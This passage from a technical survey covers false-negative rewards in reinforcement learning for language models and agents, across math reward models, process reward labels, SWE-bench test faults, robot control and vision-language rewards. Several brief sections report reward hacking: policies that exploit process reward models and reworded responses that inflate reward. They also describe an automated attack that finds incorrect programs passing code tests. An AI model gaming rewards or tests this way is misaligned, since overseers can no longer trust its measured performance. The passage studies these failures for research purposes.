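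Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured this trade-off for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They had three language models answer the 250 questions in HardVerify-Math, the benchmark of hard-to-check answers that Xu and colleagues built. The last column is calculated from the numbers they reported.

| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
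|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |
| Rule-based checker (math_verify in verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |

The reward model's J is well below the rule-based checker's at all four thresholds, even on questions chosen because their answers are hard to check by rules. The reward model would also make a poor second check for relabelling. If the two checks' errors are independent, rechecking the rejected answers at threshold 7 would raise J only from 0.68 to 0.70, and rechecking them at any of the three lower thresholds would reduce J.

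The order of the scores is more useful than any single cut-off. The four thresholds imply that a correct answer outscores a wrong one roughly 80% of the time.

### Estimated error rates for thresholded scores

El Mansouri and colleagues kept the threshold and corrected for the errors it causes. They gave an output a reward of 1 if its score was positive and 0 if it was negative, estimated how often these rewards were wrong, and applied the backward correction described earlier.

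To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in mathematics and adding bugs in code. In this test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A second mathematics reward model, Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. For code, RM-Mistral-7B accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones.

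The mathematics runs used GSM8K, and the code runs used APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Reward model (estimated J) | Policy and algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (0.59) | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% | +2.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (0.59) | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% | +6.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (0.59) | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% | +2.8 |
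| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.46) | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% | +2.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.46) | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% | +4.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.46) | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% | +2.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (0.24), code | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 9.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (0.24), code | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 8.6% | 8.7% | +0.1 |

All eight comparisons favour the correction, but only the two Llama gains in mathematics exceed 3.7 points, the difference mentioned earlier between two runs with mathematically identical updates.

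The estimated rates also seem to be a poor match for the errors that occurred during policy training. The second mathematics reward model's rates are close to one setting in the injected-error tests (20% false positives and 30% false negatives), so training with that model should lose about as much accuracy as training with those injected errors.

| Uncorrected Dr. GRPO on GSM8K | Perfect rewards | Injected errors, 20% and 30% | Reward model, estimated 21.6% and 32.4% |
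|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 65.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 53.0% | 64.0% |

The injected errors lowered scores by 8 to 13 points, while the reward model's errors lowered them by less than 2. AceMath-7B-RM also has the higher estimated J of the two mathematics reward models, but policies trained on its uncorrected rewards scored lower in all three comparisons.

The mismatch may come from how El Mansouri and colleagues built their test set. Changing a number in a correct solution often leaves arithmetic that doesn't add up, which is easier to spot than a mistake a model makes while trying to solve the problem. On real attempts at hard problems, Tao and colleagues found that AceMath-7B-RM accepted 46.4% of wrong answers at a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0 could only raise that figure, so the gap between 46.4% and 2.0% must come from the answers. The false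 negative rates also differ, at 8.3% in one test and 39.2% in the other. A designer who treated either pair of rates as a fixed property of the reward model could expect the wrong kind of error.

The sample may also have been small. Twenty percent of GSM8K's training set should give 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. But the second reward model's rates, given elsewhere in the paper as 21.57% and 32.35%, match 22 and 33 errors among 102 answers, and no whole number of errors among 747 would produce either rate. If the sample was 102 answers, AceMath-7B-RM's true false-negative rate could plausibly be from 30% to 49%.

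Under Dr. GRPO, a wrong estimate does limited harm because it only changes the size of the reward term. Using one pair of rates for every prompt is a more serious limitation, and it matters more for reward models than for rule-based checkers. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 for another would leave that loss unchanged, so this training doesn't make a score of zero mean the same thing on both prompts.

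Suppose correct answers score 2 and wrong ones −1 on one prompt, and −0.5 and −3.5 on another. The reward model separates correct from wrong answers equally well on both prompts, but a threshold of zero rejects every answer to the second. J is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so an average of the two would be wrong for both. Plain GRPO on the raw scores would handle both prompts correctly, because subtracting the group mean removes the offset. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that depend on the prompt or its difficulty to future work.

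### Subtracting what length predicts

A correct answer can also score too low because it is short. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, developed a correction for this that needs no reference answers and no retraining. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who audited rule-based checkers.) They assume that a score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + bias(length)

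The method plots the scores of many outputs against their length in characters and fits a smooth curve by locally weighted regression, which gives nearby points more weight than distant ones. It then subtracts from each score the curve's height at that output's length. This can change the order of outputs in a group, because their lengths differ. Suppose a correct answer of 400 characters scores 2.0 and a padded wrong one of 1,600 characters scores 2.6. If outputs of those lengths average 1.2 and 2.1, the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and the correct answer now ranks higher.

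Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested their method on length bias, which by 2024 was a well-known problem in training on human preferences. They calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version of the method, which combined the fitted curve with a fixed penalty per character, raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.11 points. It lowered the score for four models, by about one point at worst.

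They also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They used the reward model's scores to choose each pair from five responses to a prompt. They then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts an automatic judge's preferences for length. When calibrated scores replaced the original ones, the win rate rose from 41.0% to 50.5% in one pairing of a Llama policy with a reward model, and from 62.8% to 69.5% in one pairing with a Gemma policy.

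The simplest alternative, a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, reached 48.4% and 67.5% in the same pairings, so most of the gain didn't require a fitted curve. The outcome measure also favours any method that discourages length for its own sake. A more independent test used reward models to rank the language models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Calibration brought those rankings closer to human preferences in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of responses.

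For their method to work, Huang, Qiu and colleagues have to assume that longer outputs are, on average, neither better nor worse than shorter ones. The curve shows the average score at each length, which is the bias plus the average quality of outputs of that length, and the method subtracts both. The assumption is reasonable for chat responses that differ mainly in padding. It fails for a proof if the short outputs omit steps, because the complete proofs then deserve their higher scores. Calibration would lower those scores and could create the false negatives it was meant to remove.

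Reference answers can help tell the two cases apart. A designer could use them to identify correct outputs and fit the curve only to those. If longer outputs still score higher, correctness can't be the reason. The remaining trend is then more likely to be bias, although longer correct solutions may also be clearer. Huang, Qiu and colleagues didn't use correctness this way.

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that scored responses against a checklist. It was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but it trained better policies.

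### Scores within a checker's verdicts

Tao and colleagues combine a reward model with a rule-based checker in a method called HERO. The checker first divides the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones. The reward model's scores then set the reward within each set. If s is an answer's position between the lowest score (0) and the highest score (1) in its set, then

- reward of a rejected answer = −α + 2αs
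- reward of an accepted answer = 1 − β + 2βs

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no rejected answer can score higher than an accepted one, however high its reward model score. HERO therefore doesn't relabel false negatives, and its effect on them depends on the other answers in the group.

The table shows advantages in groups of eight under standard GRPO, assuming evenly spaced scores within each set.

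| Group | Answer | Rules alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted, six rejected | Rejected answer with the highest score | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| Seven accepted, one rejected | The rejected answer | −2.65 | −2.64 |
| All rejected | Answer with the highest score | 0 | +1.53 |
| All accepted | Answer with the lowest score | 0 | −1.53 |

In a mixed group, a wrongly rejected answer still gets a negative advantage, only slightly closer to zero than before. A lone rejected answer gets no help because there is nothing to rank it against, so its reward is always −α.

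HERO makes the most difference when the checker rejects every answer in a group. The update then pushes the policy towards a correct answer if the reward model ranks one first, but if all eight answers are wrong, it pushes the policy towards the one the reward model scores highest. A small α does not protect against this, because standardisation cancels α just as it cancels partial credit. When the checker accepts every answer, HERO introduces an error of its own by giving some correct answers a negative advantage.

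Tao and colleagues trained two policies on 2,000 problems with answers that were easy to check with rules, on 2,000 with more flexible answer formats, or on a mixture of the two. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two with hard-to-check answers, which a GPT-4-series model graded.

| Policy and training problems | Easy-to-check tests: rules / reward model / HERO | Hard-to-check tests: rules / reward model / HERO |
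|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 58.3 / 56.4 / 62.0 | 57.1 / 54.6 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 47.4 / 55.1 / 56.8 | 54.2 / 53.7 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 56.1 / 55.1 / 58.8 | 58.9 / 54.0 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 37.6 / 38.1 / 40.1 | 30.3 / 28.7 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 34.6 / 35.4 / 41.0 | 27.8 / 30.9 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.4 / 35.6 / 40.2 | 28.2 / 30.1 / 33.2 |

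HERO has the highest average in all 12 comparisons. One baseline is doubtful. When Qwen3-4B is trained with the reward model, its four scores on easy-to-check tasks are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training data, which suggests a copying error.

If HERO helps by limiting the damage from false negatives, its lead over the rules should be larger after training on hard-to-check problems than after training on easy-to-check ones. It is in three of the four comparisons. On the easy-to-check tests, for instance, Qwen3-4B's lead is 9.4 points after hard-to-check training and 3.7 after easy-to-check training. The exception is Qwen3-4B on the hard-to-check tests, where the lead is 2.3 points after hard-to-check training and 9.2 after easy-to-check training. The rules should produce few false negatives on easy-to-check problems, so the 9.2-point lead probably comes from ranking answers in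 groups that would otherwise cause no update.

Other tests by Tao and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from the rejected answers. Spreading out only the rewards of rejected answers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. The best α was 0.05 for easy-to-check problems and 0.1 or 0.2 for mixed ones. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on the easy-to-check tests and lowering it by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math.

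HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Adding the weight raised accuracy by 1.2 points on easy-to-check tests and 3.8 on hard-to-check ones. Standard GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which would cancel a weight shared by the whole group. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", so they may apply the weight after standardisation, although their formula applies it to the rewards. If the formula describes what they ran under standard GRPO, the 3.8 points are due to chance, and several of HERO's smaller gains could be too.

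Applying the checker first may also make exploitation less likely. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy exploited a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the reward model only when every rollout had failed the ordinary check avoided the problem. HERO uses its reward model more often than that, but in a mixed group a worthless answer can't earn more than an accepted one. All-rejected groups remain vulnerable because the reward model alone determines the direction in which they change the policy.

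### Adding rule scores to a reward model

OpenAI used rules to correct a reward model for safety. In this setting, a false negative is a helpful answer to a harmless request that scores below a refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024) traces some of this excessive caution to preference data from annotators who lacked precise instructions.

The method breaks the desired behaviour into simple statements about a response, such as "it refuses" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method multiplies these estimates by fitted weights and adds the total to the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a needless refusal and 0.7 to a helpful answer. If the rules subtract 0.5 from the refusal and add 0.5 to the answer, the answer then scores higher, 1.2 to 0.7.

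Unlike HERO, adding rule scores to the reward model's score doesn't guarantee that the rules will override the reward model. If the reward model had given the refusal 2.0, the refusal would have stayed ahead with the same rule scores. The rule weights must therefore be large enough to correct the reward model's mistakes, but not so large that its judgement of everything the rules don't cover hardly counts. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic responses with a known order of preference. Their policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

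By 2026, researchers were using similar lists of criteria, called rubrics, as rewards for medical and scientific answers. Gupta and Joshi's review shows that the criteria themselves can cause errors. Policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained with rubrics written with them scored 35.9. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because it would only follow the wrong criteria more closely. Likewise, if a rule in OpenAI's method classes a harmless request as one to refuse, the added score makes the false negative worse.

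### Sound steps with failed continuations

A process reward model needs a label for every step in its training data, and human labels are expensive. A common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model continues the solution several times from a given step. In the yes-or-no version, the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

This procedure measures the ability of the model that writes the continuations as well as the soundness of the step. If the problem is hard and only 5% of continuations from a sound step succeed, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a false negative label. The opposite error occurs when a continuation corrects a wrong step. If 10% of continuations do this, the wrong step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct.

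Sampling more continuations works like lowering a threshold. Increasing the number from 8 to 32 cuts the sound step's chance of being mislabeled from 66% to 19%, but raises the wrong step's chance of passing from 57% to 97%.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a second check on step labels. The model examines the continuations that reached the right answer, and any that did so by correcting the step in question no longer count as successes. This can change a label only from correct to wrong, the opposite direction from relabelling, so it removes false positives but leaves every false negative in place. It can also add false negatives if the model mistakes a clarification for a correction.

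Xie and colleagues leave the false negatives to a later stage, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the earlier step was sound. They train a reward model on the filtered labels and use it to score the same steps. When a label differs from the model's score by more than a set margin, they replace it with the score. They do this three times, with margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, if a sound step has a label of 0 and the model scores it 0.9, the new label is 0.9. Labels can go up or down, and the changes rely on the model's confidence instead of outside evidence. If the false negatives follow a pattern, such as including most sound steps in one kind of problem, the model may learn that pattern and confirm the wrong labels.

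The results on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, show which errors the method corrected. The figures are averages over the benchmark's four datasets.

| Reward model trained on | First error found in flawed solutions | Fully correct solutions recognised | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 20.1% | 71.3% | 30.4 |
| Labels after the language-model check | 35.2% | 72.5% | 44.3 |
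| Labels after both stages | 47.4% | 74.3% | 57.4 |

Nearly all the improvement is in finding errors. The share of fully correct solutions in which the reward model wrongly found a fault fell only from 28.7% to 25.7%, and most of the later stage's contribution to that drop came from one dataset. Xie and colleagues illustrate the repair of false negatives with a correct step that converts a number from base 3. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored the step 40.3 out of 100, and the final model scored it 89.1. But the model trained after the language-model check alone scored it 90.6, so the example doesn't show that the later stage fixed the error.

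The better labels also helped when the reward model chose among eight solutions written by another language model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9% after both stages. Picking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, reached 75.8%.

Xie and colleagues didn't use their reward model in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to write steps that merely look sound. Gupta and Joshi report that, for one policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model, rewording its responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

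## Code, robotics and audio

In mathematics, a checker can usually tell whether a rejection was correct by consulting a reference answer. Checkers for other tasks have less evidence. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and a camera image is only partial evidence that a robot has finished its task. In audio tasks, a model may ask good questions about a recording but answer wrongly because the replies were misleading. In all three settings, a reward can penalise good work even when the checker reads the output without error.

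### Tests that demand unstated details

SWE-bench is a benchmark of repair problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a description of a fault and the project's code from before the fix. A model changes the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test.

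That rule makes false negatives more likely, because a single unreasonable test is enough to reject a valid program. If each of 20 tests had an independent 2% chance of failing a valid program, the suite would reject 33% of valid programs.

Developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to produce diagrams that show type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description never mentions. If a valid solution organises the code differently, the import fails, the test file doesn't load, and the solution gets a zero before any test has checked its behaviour.

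In another example, from the algebra library SymPy, the original change fixed three faults, but the problem describes only one. Models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two. A second check that compared their programs with the original change would also wrongly reject them, because they lack two of its three fixes. To avoid this, the check would have to judge the programs against the problem description.

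### How many problems have faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that experts had already screened for such faults in 2024. These were the problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

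| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check unstated functionality | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI summarises this as at least 59.4% of the audited problems having tests that reject correct solutions. The figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because o3 is more likely to fail problems with faulty tests, which makes those problems more likely to be audited. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share across the benchmark would be 16.4%.

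OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

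"Broken" also covers tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which is a false positive. The agents named this as the fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, the agents' estimate is 23.3% and the engineers' is 24.7%, so the estimates are closer for faults that could reject correct work.

Such faults don't make a task impossible. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, above the maximum of roughly 76% if no model could pass a task with one of these faults. A model can sometimes guess the missing detail or remember it. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that introduced the parameter.

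### What the audits imply for training

Both benchmarks are meant for evaluating models, so the audits don't show how faulty tests affect a policy in training, but they suggest that a training set built from the same material would have similar faults. OpenAI attributes these faults to the source material, because developers write the tests to check a specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

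The percentages don't transfer because they count problems, and neither audit reports a false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi found audits of this kind of verification for agents, but no training studies.

If no rollout in a group supplies the missing detail, the group causes no GRPO update. If only one does, the update favours it over the others, even if all the programs are valid. Repeated updates like this would train the policy to guess names or recall old code. A designer who selects problems with low pass rates would probably collect more of these cases, as Xu and colleagues may have done in mathematics.

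### Replacement tests that reject the right program

Test suites can also be too weak. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attack in Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found a known-incorrect program that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attack also succeeded on at least 25.0% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a training set whose tests supply the reward.

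One repair is to have a language model write another test that rejects the wrong program, but in Rajan's study 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for this purpose were defective and also rejected the reference solution. Such a test would probably reject almost every correct program. J would then be close to zero, so the policy would learn nothing useful from the problem, whereas the weaker test at least rewarded correct programs.

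Other studies have also found tests unreliable. Rajan cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accept correct changes and reject incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programs that passed the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, but failed an extended set of tests. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

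A designer can catch the worst defects by running each new test on the reference solution and discarding the test if it fails. Rajan verifies repairs by execution, and a repair loop of this kind fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60 in total. But the Pylint test would pass this check, because its author wrote it for the reference solution. A designer needs several different correct programs to detect a test that is too narrow.

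Repairing a test once corrects the reward of every later rollout on that problem, whereas relabelling would need a second check that can recognise a correct program each time. Such a check may be hard to build. In one study that Rajan cites, a language model identified malicious code changes with only 55.4% accuracy, although deliberately deceptive changes are probably harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

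### Missed successes and false rewards in robot control

Work on robot control compared false-negative and false-positive rewards before RLVR became common. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot arm to reach a target position. The true reward was positive whenever the arm came close enough. In some runs they randomly turned positive rewards into negative ones, and in others they did the reverse. The arm still learned the task at a very high false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

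Success is rare, which probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the arm is at the target in 10 of 1,000 steps. A false-negative rate of 50% leaves 5 correct rewards and adds no false ones. A false-positive rate of 50% leaves all 10 correct rewards but adds 495 false ones. J is 0.5 in both cases, and the average reward is still highest at the target, but learning this takes far more experience in the second case.

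Lin and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that a false positive encourages the agent to return to the same wrong place. That would be true of a systematic error, but the errors in this experiment were random, so the arm had no particular place to return to.

They then designed a reward with no false positives. It is positive only if the robot's observation exactly matches the goal observation, which almost never happens with real images. To supply positive examples, the method takes a stored movement and replaces its goal with the observation the robot reached. They call this goal relabelling. Unlike the relabelling discussed so far, it changes the task rather than the verdict. The flipped-reward experiment also used goal relabelling, so agents without it may tolerate fewer false negatives.

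The exact-match reward still produces many false negatives, and Lin and colleagues remove some of them with a filter. The agent learns to estimate the total future reward from each situation, with later rewards counting for less. If each step earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 2%, an agent that has reached its goal can expect a total of 50, while an agent one step away can expect at most 49. When the estimate is above a threshold set between 49 and 50 but the reward is 0, the filter discards the example as a probable false negative.

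Discarding an example is safer than relabelling it. If the filter is wrong, the agent loses some training data, but it never receives a reward for a failure. But the estimates must be accurate to within about 2% in this case, so the filter may catch few errors early in training.

### When a vision-language model gives the reward

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that follow written instructions in video games. A vision-language model turns the agent's behaviour and the instruction into two lists of numbers, and the reward depends on how similar the lists are. These models gave high scores to behaviour that failed the instruction, including recordings played backwards. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

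The researchers compared error types by replacing the vision-language model with simulated rewards based on the game's internal state. The table shows results for three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent earns the novelty reward by reaching unfamiliar situations, and its learning score is higher when it collects more reward sooner.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Agents that reached the goal | Learning score |
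|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards with false positives near targets | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards that ignore the order of steps | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Huang, Liu and colleagues treat the novelty-only agent as one whose instruction rewards are all false negatives. By that reasoning, losing every correct instruction reward lowered the learning score only from 0.608 to 0.550, while false positives lowered it to 0.183 or less. But false negatives do so little harm only when the agent has another source of guidance, such as the novelty reward. In the first two rows, where agents had no novelty reward, those with correct instruction rewards always succeeded and those with none always failed.

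A second simulation produced the same ordering, but its error rates aren't directly comparable because one version removed the reward from a given percentage of the correct locations, while the other added a reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of all locations. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 each, a setting of 20% would remove rewards worth 2 in the first version and add false rewards worth 20 in the second.

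### How the conformal threshold works

To reduce false positives, Huang, Liu and colleagues replaced the continuous score with a single reward that the agent receives only if the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold using conformal prediction, a family of methods that rely on examples with known labels to limit an error rate.

1. Collect examples of behaviour that fulfils its instruction.
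2. Score each example with the vision-language model.
3. Choose the share of successes that the reward should recognise, in this case 90%.
4. Find the highest threshold that a new success would still reach with at least that probability.
5. During training, give a reward of 1 the first time the score reaches the threshold and no reward below it.

With 19 known successes, for example, a new success from the same source is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking. It has a 2 in 20 chance of scoring below the second-lowest known success, so the threshold is set at that success's score.

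The published procedure sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the successes' scores, which would deny a reward to about 90% of successes. This conflicts with the guarantee, which requires roughly the 10th percentile. Test results from Huang, Liu and colleagues fit the lower threshold, since their reward models recognised 95% to 98% of successes.

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long task. If the reward detects 90% of successes and the misses are independent, an agent that correctly follows ten instructions in a row receives all ten rewards only 35% of the time. The miss rate may also be higher in training than in calibration, because an agent that is still learning may succeed clumsily and score lower than the known successes.

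The threshold limits false negatives but not false positives, because it is calculated without using failures. For the two main reward models, 27% to 30% of the test examples that passed the threshold in Minigrid, a simple grid world, were failures. To grant rewards only at high confidence, a designer would need to set the threshold from the scores of failures and accept however many successes it missed.

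The single thresholded reward raised scores by an average of 36.5% over the original vision-language rewards. Nearly all of that came from Minigrid, where scores rose by 151% with one reward model and 53% with the other. In Montezuma's Revenge and Crafter, a survival game, the changes ranged from −3.5% to +14%. The new reward is also given only once, while the original could be given repeatedly, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

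Huang, Liu and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for instructions that the model too often reports as fulfilled. This helped in Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge but lowered scores in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water. A correction based on frequency reduces the reward for these necessary repetitions as well as for false positives. Neither version of the reward on its own matched the novelty reward. The full method combined with the novelty reward scored 0.267 to 0.279 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 0.174 for the novelty reward alone.

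### Reducing the penalty for misleading audio feedback

*Think2Listen* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings without direct access to the audio. The model receives a written description of the recording and can query an audio model up to four times before answering. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

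The audio model sometimes gives a misleading reply. The policy may send it the right question about a speaker's accent, receive a false description of a vowel and choose the wrong accent. The penalty then applies to everything the policy wrote, including the useful question. This isn't a false negative in the usual sense, because the final answer is wrong.

To find such cases, another language model reconstructs which answers the policy considered plausible before and after each reply. It doesn't see the correct answer. The method flags a rollout if its final answer is wrong and a reply to a useful question narrowed two candidates, one of them correct, to the wrong one. It then reduces the penalty, but only in groups that also contain a correct answer. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the new reward is

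reward = −β + (1 − β)u

β = 0.5 + 0.5 × σ((ρ − 0.5) / 0.1)

Here ρ is the share of the group's wrong rollouts that the method flagged, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The reference value u is the average reward of the unflagged rollouts, or zero if that average is positive.

For example, if three of eight rollouts are correct and the method flags one of the five wrong ones, ρ is 0.2, β is about 0.52 and u is −1/7. The flagged rollout's reward rises from −1 to −0.59. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from two other treatments.

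| Treatment of the flagged rollout | Three correct | Four other wrong | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reduced penalty | +1.28 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Left out of the update | +1.15 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Relabelled as correct | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Relabelling would push the policy towards an answer known to be wrong. The reduced penalty still pushes the policy away from that answer, but less strongly, so a mistaken flag does less damage than a mistaken relabelling.

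The reference value u keeps a flagged rollout's advantage negative, because the formula always puts its reward below the average of the unflagged rollouts and therefore below the group average. Halving the penalty wouldn't guarantee this. If only one of eight rollouts is correct and a flagged one gets −0.5, the group average is −0.69, so the flagged rollout would have a positive advantage. In the same group, the formula gives it −0.86, below the average of −0.73.

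The penalty returns to almost its full size when most failures in a group are flagged. This keeps the policy from gaining much by repeating the same kind of error, but the method therefore helps least on recordings where the audio model misleads nearly every rollout.

On 490 held-out questions from MMSU, a spoken-language benchmark, accuracy was 68.7% with the reduced penalty and 66.0% with ordinary GRPO. The difference is about 13 questions, or 0.9 standard errors if the two policies' errors are independent. A run with the method averaged 50.81% accuracy during training, compared with 50.04% for an earlier run without it. The full system reached 71.2% on MMSU, but it also used worked examples from a teacher model and a different selection of training questions.

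The method changed only 5.26% of rewards, so a large effect would be surprising. Its flags are also uncertain, because human reviewers found both reconstructed lists of plausible answers reasonable in 75 of 100 sampled cases, and the method never checks the audio model's replies against the recording. The policy may have misread an accurate reply.

A separate test supports the idea that bad feedback causes some of the failures. Wang and colleagues took questions that the trained policy had answered wrongly, replaced the audio descriptions and replies with ones that people had checked by listening, and had the policy answer again. It corrected 38.7% of its mistakes on one benchmark and 37.5% on another. With the original feedback, it corrected 0% and 4.2% when it answered again. Most of the mistakes remained even with accurate feedback, so misleading replies can't explain all of them.
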